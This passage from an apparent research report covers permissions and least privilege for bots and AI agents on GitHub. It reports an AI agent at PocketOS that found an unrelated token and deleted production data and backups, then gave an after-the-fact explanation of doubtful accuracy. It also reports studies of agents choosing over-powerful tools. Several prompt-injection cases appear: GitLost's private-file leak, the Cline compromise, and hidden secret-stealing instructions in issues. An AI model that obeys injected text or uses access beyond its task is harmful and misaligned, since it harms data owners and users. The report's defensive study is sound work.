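
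### An agent's needs depend on its task

Bots and agents differ most in how anyone can establish *U*. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary app does a fixed set of things, so an analyst can read its code and work out why it needs each permission. The tools that do this for GitHub actions make mistakes, but a correct answer exists. An agent has no fixed program to analyse. Its needs depend on a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be quite different.

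To allow for this, let *U*(*t*) be the permissions needed for a task *t*. The excess then also depends on the task:

*E*(*t*) = *G* − *U*(*t*)

The table applies this to an invented assistant, loosely based on one that Parkinson and colleagues describe. The assistant's credential lets it read repository A's issues, write A's code, read repository B's code, and change A's settings.

| Task | Needed, *U*(*t*) | Excess, *E*(*t*) |
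|---|---|---|
| Summarise A's open issues | Read A's issues | Write A's code, read B's code, change A's settings |
| Fix A's failing build | Write A's code | Read A's issues, read B's code, change A's settings |
| Copy a fix from B into A | Write A's code, read B's code | Read A's issues, change A's settings |

None of the tasks needs permission to change settings, so the maintainer can remove it permanently. Every other permission is necessary for one task and excess for another, so removing that excess would mean changing the credential between tasks. A study that compared the grant with everything the agent did in a month would miss this task-by-task excess.

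Real credentials can be far broader than a task requires. Parkinson and colleagues calculate that a classic token with the `repo` scope gives an agent about 40 tools through GitHub's own connector, including 16 that can write, and that these tools work in every repository the user can access. Summarising one repository's issues takes two read-only tools.

Permission creep is also better measured over a longer period, such as three months, by checking whether the permissions that none of the agent's tasks needed have grown since the previous period. Comparing individual tasks would be misleading. If a developer asks the assistant for the build fix on Monday and the summary on Tuesday, its excess permissions change overnight, though nobody has changed its credential.

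*U*(*t*) can even change during a task. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent summarising an issue may find that it depends on another issue, which the user never mentioned, and sensibly read that too. Prompt injection exploits the same ability to pick up new instructions during a task, so we can't assume that the agent needed to do everything it tried to do.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It treats an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task would succeed without it. For example, a skill that analyses a repository might also send its report to an outside service. That would be over-privileged if the user wanted a local summary, but not if they asked to share the report. The researchers' system classified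 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%) as over-privileged. This figure counts skills that took unnecessary actions in tests, so it isn't comparable with the figures for workflows, which mostly concern permissions that a program held and may never have used.

An agent's activity is also a poor guide to the permissions it needs, because it may use some it could have done without. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested this in simulated tasks where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Parkinson and colleagues report that six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. In a follow-up with eight models, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling each tool's privilege level cut such choices by up to half. If labels can change which tools an agent chooses, a log of the tools it used isn't a reliable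 record of what it needs.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that because an agent's task arrives as text, a system can work out the necessary permissions before the work begins and withhold the rest. No company could do this for every task it gives an employee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting permissions to the current task and adjusting them as it changes. The weak point is working out permissions from text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may cover more than the user intended.

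### GitLost, a demonstration

*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026), published by the security company Noma, describes a weakness in an agent built with GitHub Agentic Workflows. When someone assigned an issue, the agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team opened an issue in a public repository, and the agent copied the contents of a file from a private repository into a public comment.

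The team used its own repositories, and Levi doesn't report that anyone lost data. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible with this configuration despite GitHub's safeguards, but not how many organisations were exposed.

According to GitHub's documentation, reading other private repositories requires additional authentication, so someone had to set up the agent's wide access. GitLost therefore resembles the cross-repository tokens that people give bots, not a generous default that a maintainer left in place.

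Whether least privilege would have helped depends on what the agent was for. If it only had to answer questions about the public repository, it didn't need private access, and removing that access would have prevented the leak. If it was supposed to use the private repositories, it needed the access, and the mistake was letting the same agent read strangers' requests and reply in public.

Willison recounts that two other researchers had already demonstrated a similar leak in 2025, using an agent connected to GitHub through a user's token. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed that GitHub's documentation include a warning about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub hadn't added it when the article appeared.

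### Two incidents with confirmed harm

Cline, which makes a coding agent, was compromised in February 2026. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the compromise to a workflow the project had added two months earlier that used an agent to sort incoming issues. The agent could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue.

The workflow's declared permissions were narrow. It could read the repository and write to issues, which is about what the task needs, and a scan of workflow files would have found little wrong with it. But it shared a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse, with the workflow that published Cline's releases. Someone who controlled the agent could use that cache to reach the publishing secrets.

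A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline didn't act until Khan published it on 9 February. The project then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February an unauthorised party used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

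The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though some may have come from automated systems rather than separate developers. Cline describes the effect as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was unchanged.

The limits on the workflow's token worked. Cline found no unauthorised changes to its source code, which the workflow had no permission to alter. The harm came through a credential the agent was never given, much as the harm in March 2025 came through stolen personal access tokens. For a case like this, *G* has to include everything the agent can reach, or the formula will show no excess just before an attack. Cline also removed all its AI workflows, so a project may drop an agent because of an incident rather than because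 its maintainers are tired.

At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, an agent caused harm without an attacker. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume that held the production database and its backups.

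PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. Crane didn't know that Railway's tokens allowed any action in the account, including deletion. The company restored a three-month-old backup, and customers had to reconstruct their bookings by hand. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage, which its AI-generated summary may have taken from Crane's timeline. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later restored the lost data from separate disaster backups.

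Crane also quotes the agent's written explanation that it guessed and broke its rules. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible but inaccurate explanation after the fact. The token's permissions matter more, since a token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever led the agent to attempt it.

The PocketOS incident is the clearest case in which comparing agents with bots underestimates the danger. A rule-based bot would probably have left the token unused, but the agent went looking for a credential unrelated to its task.

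### Counting harm separately from demonstrations

Collections of incidents mix events such as GitLost with events such as the deletion at PocketOS. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates them. Of its 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. The 24% isn't the chance that an agent will cause harm, because the registry doesn't include uneventful runs.

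The proportion mainly reflects where the records came from. In the full registry of 487 records, 285 came from vulnerability reports and research demonstrations, and only five of those involved real harm. By contrast, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which relied largely on user complaints, found confirmed harm in 158 of 290 reports of agents misusing file access. Another 49 reports demonstrated an attack, and the remaining 83 described a weakness without showing any effect.

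Ideally, such a registry would show whether agents with more permission cause more harm, but Kumar and colleagues left tool privilege out of their analysis because too few sources recorded it. They found real harm in 54% of records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of records about agents that need approval, but they warn against attributing the difference to autonomy. Most records about agents that need approval came from researchers' disclosures, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy.

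The causes also vary. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorted 199 incidents, 67 of them involving coding agents, by main cause. Instructions from an untrusted source accounted for 82. Another 27 involved actions that a human process would have restricted or required someone to confirm. Narrower permissions could reduce the harm in both groups, but the labels don't show how many of these incidents involved unnecessary permissions.

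People may also misjudge what an agent can do. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 cases from public reports about three coding agents. In 17 of them, a control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Only three cases involved the failure of a control that the user had understood correctly. Crane's mistaken belief about the Railway token is the same kind of problem, though it involved a hosting provider's token rather than an agent's own settings.

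### Hidden text addressed to agents

Agents that read issues will encounter instructions from people other than their user. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published the first large count of such instructions on GitHub, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* They examined about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that agents receive but GitHub doesn't display to people.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, most of it markers for ordinary software or notes to human editors. The researchers used language models to narrow these down to 13,141 possible instructions to AI, discarded 7,890 that came entirely from projects' own templates, and reviewed the rest by hand. This left 2,281 findings in 435 repositories.

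| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents, for example to stop two of them taking the same issue | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an AI writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting agents or asking them to identify themselves | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

98% of the findings weren't attacks, though a few of these were self-serving, such as requests for agents to add a project's promotional header to other people's files. The rate of findings in new issues and pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, mostly because more projects were coordinating their agents this way. Attacks showed no clear trend.

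The 43 attacks were about one in every 3.3 million items, but the attackers chose their targets with some care. Twenty-four of the attacks addressed an agent run by the project itself, and 19 were in repositories owned by six large technology companies. The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal secrets available to the agent.

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by replaying them against five models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instruction. The fifth, a small, fast model, followed all or part of it in eight of the 43 cases (19%). No model took the instructed actions when the researchers removed the hidden text. Each model gave only one response to each attack, and the setup only approximated the real projects' agents, so 19% isn't an estimate of how often such attacks succeed on GitHub.

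The count also excludes attacks in visible text, and a malicious request can look like an ordinary issue, as it did in GitLost. A low rate per item doesn't mean a low risk for a large project whose agent reads every new issue. The secrets and write access available to that agent determine how much an attacker could gain from a single success.

The harmless findings matter for the definition of *U* because an agent can't treat every instruction in a comment as hostile if projects routinely direct their agents through comments. Its legitimate task may depend on text that its user never saw. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers in ten projects that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment could type the same words, and an agent's response would depend on whether it checks who wrote them. The researchers didn't test this, and they found no attack that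 copied a project's real markers.

### Predictions

The argument gives several predictions that researchers could test, some of them with public data.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents that start read-only will hold less unneeded write access than agents that rely on a project's default | Untested. The defaults differ, but nobody has compared the access that agents end up with |
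| Agents' permissions will grow faster than their tasks require | Untested. The permissions of Anthropic's app have apparently grown, and GHAgentCI records past versions of agent workflow files |
| Developers who face more permission prompts will save broader standing approvals | Indirect. Developers report becoming less careful, but no study has linked the number of prompts to the rules they save |
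| Many projects that drop an agent will leave its app or keys active | Plausible. Abandoned apps keep their access on GitHub's marketplace, but the rate after removing an agent is unknown |
| Agents that combine private data, strangers' text and public replies will leak data even without write access to code | Demonstrated in GitLost. Levi reports no real theft |
| Agents' errors will use excess permission more often than bots' errors do | One clear case, at PocketOS. No comparable counts exist for bots and agents |
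| Failures will do more harm when the agent can reach more | Consistent with PocketOS and Cline. Kumar and colleagues had too little data on permissions to test it |

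## Technical limits on what bots and agents may do

If an agent can do more harm when it can reach more, limiting its access should help. Whether a given limit has helped is harder to establish, because an attack that fails usually leaves nothing to count. The evidence for these limits can reach one of four levels, from strongest to weakest:

1. Measured fall in harm: projects that use the limit suffer fewer thefts, leaks or outages than they otherwise would.
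2. Measured fall in exposure: programs hold less access that they don't need, or test attacks that used to work now fail.
3. Adoption only: researchers know how many projects use the limit, but not what difference it makes.
4. Reasoned expectation: the mechanism should work, but nobody has measured its effect.

No limit reaches the first level, and only one reaches the second.

| Limit | Best evidence so far |
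|---|---|
| Read-only default token | Reasoned expectation |
| Read-only token for workflows that Dependabot triggers | Reasoned expectation |
| Blocking risky triggers and protecting the cache | Reasoned expectation |
| Declaring permissions for each job | Adoption, plus one comparison of exposure between projects |
| Tools that watch a workflow and recommend a smaller grant | Reasoned expectation; tests cover only their accuracy |
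| Pinning actions to an exact version | Adoption only |
| Short-lived credentials | Reasoned expectation, supported by one incident |
| Checking each step's requests against a policy | Measured fall in exposure, in tests |
| Separating an agent's reading from its writing | Adoption only |
| Removing a permission to see whether an agent needs it | Reasoned expectation; tests cover only detection |
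| Temporary permissions that an agent pays for from a budget | Reasoned expectation |

### Read-only defaults

In April 2021, GitHub introduced the `permissions` field and a setting for the default token's access, but left that access at read and write (GitHub, 2021). On 2 February 2023, GitHub called the old default "too permissive" and made the default read-only for new accounts and projects (GitHub, 2023).

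The change did not affect existing enterprises, organisations or repositories, or many new repositories. A new repository in a personal account gets a read-only token, but one in an organisation inherits the organisation's setting. If a company set up its organisation in 2019 and never changed the setting, a repository it creates there today still starts with a token that can write.

Nobody seems to have measured how much excess permission the new default prevented. Personal accounts would allow a good test, because repositories created just before and just after the change should otherwise be similar. Researchers could compare the two groups using job logs, which show what each token could do.

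GitHub was stricter with Dependabot. Dependabot's pull requests bring in outside code, and a malicious library could use the token of the workflow that tests it. From 1 March, GitHub (2021) gave most workflows triggered by Dependabot a read-only token and no secrets, in both public and private repositories, whatever their settings. This broke some workflows, and users complained. In October, GitHub (2021) let users give the token more permissions in their workflow files again, but kept read-only as the default. Two months later, GitHub (2021) made the read-only token compulsory for a few less common events.

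GitHub told maintainers who still needed write access or secrets after the March restriction that they could use the `pull_request_target` trigger, but warned them to read its security advice first. Attackers have since exploited that trigger often enough for GitHub to restrict it. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), public repositories would block the trigger from December 2, a month later than first planned, unless a policy explicitly allowed it. The change doesn't affect private repositories or override policies that projects have already set.

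Unlike the 2023 change, which gave old repositories the safer token only if their owners opted in, this one covers existing projects. Maintainers have to act if they want to keep the risky behaviour.

Cache permissions have narrowed too. In June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows that outsiders can trigger may still read the default branch's cache but no longer write to it. This change would probably have blocked the route from Cline's issue-sorting agent to Cline's publishing secrets, but it came four months after the compromise.

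### Declaring permissions for each job

A maintainer can list a job's permissions in the workflow file instead of relying on the default. For activeadmin's Markdown check, this takes only two lines. Reviewers can see these lines in the file, and a later change to the project's default won't affect them.

In the run logs that Palo Alto Networks examined, projects that declared permissions were over-privileged much less often than those that didn't. This is the best evidence that declarations reduce exposure, but maintainers who declare permissions may also be more careful in other ways. No study seems to have recorded what the same job's token could do before and after its maintainer added a declaration.

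Even a correct declaration gives every step in the job the same access. Handing each step its own narrow token doesn't fully solve this, Moazen and colleagues explain, because the runner, the program that carries out the job, still makes the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` available to every step. A maintainer could remove all permissions from that token, but would then be storing several long-lived credentials in place of one shared, short-lived token.

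Knowing which permissions to declare is usually the hard part. GitHub's Monitor tool works this out by using a local proxy to record the requests a workflow sends to GitHub. A companion tool, Advisor, combines the results of several runs. GitHub tells maintainers they can stop using the tools once they have applied the recommendation, and add permissions later as needed.

But a job that stops needing a permission doesn't fail, so using the tools once can remove today's excess without preventing permission creep.

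### Pinning actions to a fixed version

In the `changed-files` attack, the malicious code spread through moved version labels. A maintainer can guard against this by identifying an action by its commit hash, a long string that refers to one exact version, instead of by a label. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that GitHub describes a full hash as the only way to make sure an action can't change, and that organisations can make hashes compulsory.

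Pinning an action controls which code can use the job's permissions but doesn't change the permissions themselves. An attacker who takes over the action therefore can't immediately use the token of every project that runs it.

Few projects reference actions by hash. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) cites earlier research in which fewer than 3% of repositories followed the advice to do so. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found a hash in 6.3% of 382 workflows, with rates from 2.7% for Python to 15.8% for Java. The practice seems to be growing. In the workflow histories that Rostami Mazrae and colleagues studied, references by hash rose by 7,235 while references by version label fell by 7,112. The two numbers are so close that maintainers were probably converting old references.

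Researchers could use the 2025 attack to study how well pinning works, not just how many projects adopt it. They could take the projects that ran `changed-files` while its labels pointed to malicious code, and compare leaks between those that pinned it to a hash and those that used a label. A hash chosen before the attack should have protected a project completely, so any leaks among the pinned projects would show how pinning fails in practice. For example, an update bot might have replaced a safe hash with the malicious one.

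The main drawback of pinning is that it blocks good changes to an action as well as bad ones. In June, GitHub (2026) changed `actions/checkout` to block a common attack, in which a `pull_request_target` workflow fetches an outsider's code and runs it with access to the project's secrets. Workflows that used a version label got the fix automatically, while those that used a hash had to upgrade. In a survey for *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), 26% of respondents said they encountered outdated actions frequently or nearly always, and another 56% said they sometimes did.

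Bots can keep hashes up to date, and Dependabot appears in 69.2% of the histories that Rostami Mazrae and colleagues examined. But each update adds a pull request for maintainers who may already have too many. If they merge these updates without review, a malicious release can still get in a little later.

Pinning by hash is also weak because it fixes only the action named in the workflow, and that action may call others by label. The malicious code reached tj-actions through a nested action, so pinning only the outer one might not have kept it out. In March, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that hashes are hard to manage at scale and planned a section of the workflow file that would lock every action, including those called by other actions. If any code didn't match its recorded hash, the run would stop before the jobs began.

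### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires gives a thief less time to use it. The SpotBugs attacker waited three months before using the stolen token, and a one-day token would have expired by then.

The `changed-files` attack provides more support, because most of the exposed secrets GitGuardian found soon expired. No other limit here comes as close to having evidence about harm. But this is one incident, and nobody compared projects that stored long-lived keys with similar projects that didn't.

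A short token lifetime doesn't reduce excess permission, and it doesn't help if the attacker's code is already running. The malicious JavaScript packages of 2026 used each job's token during the job.

Replacing stored credentials also depends on what other services accept. GitHub no longer requires a stored personal access token for Copilot's command-line program, but many Python projects still appeared to use a stored token to publish in 2026.

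GitHub's March plans include tying each secret that has to be long-lived to a particular workflow, branch or environment. Repositories and organisations have normally made secrets available much more widely. If SpotBugs had been able to tie each secret to the workflow that needed it, the workflow the attacker started would have received none.

Another control might have stopped that workflow from running. By default, anyone who can write to a repository can trigger its workflows, but GitHub (2026) now lets administrators allow a person to contribute code without letting them run workflows. This would have protected SpotBugs only if the stolen token couldn't also be used to change the rule.

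### How Granite checks each step

Granite, the research system that Moazen and colleagues built, gives each step in a job different access without requiring changes to the workflow file. It works as follows:

1. GitHub sends the job and its `GITHUB_TOKEN` to the runner. Granite hands the token to a controller in a separate container and removes it from everything the steps can read.
2. Just before a step starts, the controller issues a temporary identifier for that step. The step receives this wherever it would normally have received the token.
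3. When the step sends a request to GitHub, the request passes through the controller with the identifier attached.
4. The controller works out which step sent the request and which permission it requires, then checks the policy that a developer approved for that step and triggering event.
5. If the policy allows the request, the controller replaces the identifier with the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses and records the reason.
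6. The controller cancels the identifier when the step ends and deletes the token when the job ends.

In activeadmin's Markdown check, the policy would let `changed-files` read pull requests but not write to them. If a malicious version tried to approve a pull request, the controller would block it. The action could try to contact GitHub directly, but it would have only the identifier, which GitHub doesn't accept.

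Moazen and colleagues tested Granite on the 42 jobs in which, on average, only one of six steps with write access needed it. Granite could remove write access from the other five, about 83.3% of the steps that held it. They also wrote ten attacks based on jobs in popular repositories, and seven of the attacks tried to get around Granite. All ten worked on the ordinary runner, and Granite stopped them all. Steps took 7.9% longer on average with Granite.

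These results are good evidence that Granite reduces exposure, but they don't show how often it would have prevented real harm. The 83.3% applies only to jobs that were already over-privileged. The policies also came from runs the researchers had just observed, whereas a developer might approve a policy that is too broad.

Granite's compatibility with existing workflows is less certain. Of 48 jobs, 39 ran successfully, eight failed with or without Granite, and one failed because Granite blocks access to the machine's Docker controls by design. But the researchers ran this test in a mode that records requests without blocking any. When Granite enforces a policy, it blocks requests whose required permission it can't identify, including those made through GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main programming interfaces. Some of the 39 jobs might therefore fail when a policy is enforced.

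A project also has to run Granite on its own machines, because outsiders can't modify the runners that GitHub hosts. Granite protects only the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so it wouldn't have stopped the thefts that led from SpotBugs to tj-actions. Even with Granite, a malicious step can misuse a permission it needs or alter a file that a later step is allowed to commit.

### Separating an agent's reading from its writing

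GitHub Agentic Workflows limits agents in a different way. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The system therefore never gives the agent direct write access:

1. The agent runs in its own container with read-only access to GitHub. Other containers hold the keys for GitHub and the language model, and add them to the agent's requests. A firewall limits which websites the agent can contact.
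2. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it calls a tool that records the request without carrying it out.
3. After the agent has finished, the system discards types of request that the maintainer didn't allow and enforces a limit on their number, such as three pull requests per run. It also checks the content, and can remove secrets and web addresses.
4. A separate job, which has the necessary write permission, carries out the requests that remain.

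GitHub concludes that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository, but the agent can still affect it indirectly. If a maintainer allows the agent to open pull requests, a stranger who manipulates the agent can get it to open one. GitHub also lets maintainers configure outputs that merge pull requests automatically. Any account of an agent's write access should therefore include every output that the second job will accept.

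GitLost shows another weakness of this design, because the maintainer had allowed the agent to post public comments, and one of them exposed a private file. A filter that looks for passwords may not recognise an ordinary business document as private. Four months before Noma published GitLost, GitHub said it planned controls based on whether a repository is private and who wrote the text the agent reads. These controls would address the problem more directly than a stricter limit on the number of comments.

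The separation adds one job to each GitHub workflow, which is less of a burden than having a person approve every action. Many new agent workflows use this system, but nobody has compared their failures with those of agents that have write access.

### Aletheia and the test of removing a permission

Coding agents often take instructions from files in the repository, such as `AGENTS.md`, which may tell them how to run tests or format code. An attacker who can edit such a file can add a request for access that the task doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing permissions one at a time.

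In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the agent's instruction file also includes an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server. A language model identifies three permissions the upload needs: reading the archive, running a transfer program, and connecting to the server. The agent does the task once with all three permissions, then three more times, each time starting from the original files with a different permission removed. The upload instruction stays in place for every run, and the same tests check the renamed function.

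Aletheia runs an agent on the same task twice, removing one permission before the second run. It counts that permission as unnecessary for the task if the agent succeeds both times and the removal actually reduced the agent's access. The second condition matters because permissions can overlap. For example, removing permission to read one file has no effect if the agent can still read the whole folder.

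A failed run is much weaker evidence that the agent needed *p*, because it may have chosen a bad plan or run out of turns. A maintainer also can't safely remove every permission that Aletheia flags. Suppose an agent has two editing tools and can complete the task with either. Aletheia will report each as unnecessary, but if the maintainer removes both, the agent can't edit anything. *U*(*t*) then isn't a single set, because either tool would do.

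Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the experiment and three of 85 harmless ones (3.5%). Every test used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same task, renaming a function. That task requires very little access, so almost any additional request will look unnecessary. Even a legitimate instruction to publish a release could look suspicious, because publishing isn't part of the task. Shi and colleagues accept that files should be tested on tasks that reflect their intended use.

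The method would be less effective against an attack that needs no extra permission. If the task requires reading private files and posting comments, removing either permission makes the task fail, so Aletheia reports nothing even if the file contains instructions to post something private.

Checking one of the harmless files took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22. That is fast and cheap enough for a maintainer to run the check whenever someone changes an instruction file, though a file that requests *n* permissions needs *n* + 1 runs for each task.

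### When the necessary permissions are unknown in advance

Limits that don't depend on predicting a program's behaviour carry over well from bots to agents. A read-only default, an expiring token and a pinned version of the agent's own action work the same way whatever the agent decides to do. A job's declared permissions also carry over as an upper limit, though one that will be too broad for many tasks.

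Limits based on past behaviour do worse. While Granite observes a workflow, it adds each new permission a step uses to the proposed policy and never removes any. An ordinary action may use every permission it needs within a few runs, but an agent may not. Suppose an agent, running as a single step, answers a question on Monday and changes code on Tuesday. If the maintainer stops observing on Monday, the policy blocks Tuesday's work. If the maintainer waits until Tuesday, the policy lets the agent change code even when it only needs to answer a question.

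Granite may not control the agent at all, because an action such as Anthropic's can use an app's token instead of the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Predicting future tasks from past ones is also difficult with GitHub's Monitor.

Maintainers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving different tasks to different workflows. One workflow could answer questions with read access to code. Another could make changes, but only trusted people could start it. This works best when the tasks fall into a few clear groups.

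For less predictable work, Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent borrow permissions. The agent starts with a small set and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each added permission expires and uses part of a budget, and more powerful permissions use more of it. The agent can see how much each permission uses, so it can choose a method that uses less or return a permission early.

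Some combinations are forbidden at any price, including the one behind GitLost: untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out. The cost rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, through a multiplier:

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

Here *φ* is the fraction of the combination that the agent has already reached. With one of the three elements the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third element. Giving back a permission doesn't lower *φ* during the same session, because the agent may still retain what it read.

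This would let *G* change with the task, which fixed grants can't do. But Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested whether agents would respond sensibly to the costs, or whether owners could set those costs well. An attacker might also persuade an agent to spend its budget on the attacker's request.

### Why developers don't use the available tools

When GitHub released its Monitor, it said one reason maintainers keep broad tokens is that workflows with them "just work" and can break if their permissions are reduced. A workflow may need a permission only when a test fails or a release goes out, so one successful run doesn't show that a narrower token is safe. The maintainer sees a broken job immediately, while the benefit of a narrower token is protection against an attack that may never happen.

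The tools can also cause jobs to fail. When Moazen and colleagues ran jobs with GitHub's Monitor, 11 that worked under Granite failed. Seven lost their connection to GitHub after an hour, three exceeded their time limits, and one received a response that the tool couldn't handle. The researchers suspect that the way the Monitor intercepts network traffic contributed to the lost connections. A maintainer who tried the tool on one of these jobs might reasonably stop using it.

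Complaints about security tools in general suggest that poor results matter as much as difficult installation. *When Developers Build Security Tools for Themselves* (Adewole, Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) analysed 196 discussions from Reddit, GitHub and Stack Overflow, along with 998 security actions from GitHub's marketplace. The discussions most often concerned risks from outside libraries (27.0%) and whether a tool's findings were accurate (26.5%). Usability came up in 16.8% and reliability in 11.2%. Many tools already offered the features developers discussed, but developers still complained about false alarms and results they couldn't act on.

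Only 5.6% of the discussions, or 11 posts, concerned access control. Developers may rarely think about permissions, but the low share could also reflect the search, which focused on tools that scan code and libraries. Adewole and colleagues didn't ask people why they had rejected a permission tool, and no other study seems to have either.

Turning a tool on doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. *Beyond the YAML File* cites a study of popular repositories in which only 13.5% of those that had enabled CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, used it. A permission tool could have the same problem if nobody applies its recommendations.

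Researchers could find out which obstacle matters most by sending maintainers pull requests that narrow the permissions in their workflow files. Some of the pull requests would also include evidence that the workflow's less common jobs still ran. If maintainers accepted those much more often, fear of breaking something would be a likely explanation for keeping broad permissions. If maintainers ignored both kinds, they might simply have little time for another pull request.

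## Project rules and human review

Maintainers who don't use a permission tool can still make rules about who may add a bot, who must check its work, and who may switch it off. Many projects have written such rules since the start of 2026, but no study seems to have tested whether any of them reduces harm from bots or agents in software projects. The nearest thing to a test is Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, in which people who had to approve every action still let through about 40% of the overreach.

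| Practice | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Deciding who may add or trigger a bot | Adopted, not tested |
| Having a person review the work | Adopted; tested only in a simulation outside software |
| Banning agents that act without approval | Adopted, not tested |
| Labelling bots and AI-assisted work | Adopted; one study of its effect on reviews, none on harm |
| Removing unused access | Adopted, not tested |
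| An off switch | Adopted; in one case a switch worked once and then failed |

### Approving a task or a credential

Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and its rules cover approving, identifying and stopping them. The May 2024 version of its bot policy requires operators to get approval for each task before the bot starts, except for small tests and edits to the operator's own pages. The operator describes the task and shows that other editors want it. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced editors, usually allows a short supervised trial before deciding. A new task generally needs a new request, so an operator whose bot is approved to remove deleted categories from articles must ask again before using it to remove deleted files.

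On GitHub, by contrast, an owner who installs an app approves a list of permissions and may never write down what the app is for. Wikipedia's approach makes it harder for a bot's duties to grow unnoticed and gives reviewers a clear statement of *U*. But it doesn't limit what the bot's account can do. A bot approved to fix categories can still edit article text, so its excess permission stays the same.

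Wikipedia is stricter about bots with administrator powers. Only an administrator may run one, and if that person loses administrator rights, the bot normally loses them too. A GitHub App can keep its access after the person who installed it has left.

Rules about who may add a bot also depend on people knowing that the rules apply to them. Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source projects use, forbids bots from joining a channel without permission from the channel's operators. The minutes of Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) record that people kept deploying two kinds of AI agent anyway. Several had sent emails suggesting they thought the policy didn't cover their software. The network's staff assume that a language model may take any action its software allows, which is a good reason to limit the software as well as write a rule.

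### Written policies on AI contributions

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched GitHub's 2,000 most starred active repositories and found AI policies in 245 of them (12%). They added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds require close human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code.

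The researchers conclude that projects still largely forbid autonomous agents, but they counted only 26 explicit bans, so at most 9% of the policies contain one. Many other projects probably rule out unattended agents by requiring close human involvement, although a contributor might not realise this.

LLVM, a large project that makes tools for building compilers, has one of the clearest bans on AI agents acting in a project's spaces without human approval. Its policy, which was in place by 22 January according to Rudra's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* (2026), names GitHub's `@claude` as an example of such an agent. The policy also bans review tools that post comments nobody has checked. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review the output before asking anyone else to.

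LLVM adopted the policy because reviewing takes a lot of maintainers' time, and it wants each contribution to be worth that time. A maintainer who sees a violation posts a standard reply asking the contributor to justify the work. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the discussion. LLVM reports no measurements of the policy's effects. When LLVM's Project Council accepted the policy, it said it expected to refine the rules with experience.

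The policy limits agents' autonomy but doesn't change anyone's credentials. LLVM grants commit access liberally and considers this a big part of how the project has grown. If a developer with that access runs an agent on their own computer, the agent may be able to commit code too, and the ban then depends on the developer checking what the agent does.

Two other projects that Hora and colleagues quote restrict who can submit work, or when:

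- **Docusaurus**, Facebook's tool for building documentation sites, requires contributors to discuss significant changes and get approval before opening a pull request. The reason it gives is that people sometimes send a thousand lines of obviously AI-generated code for features nobody requested.
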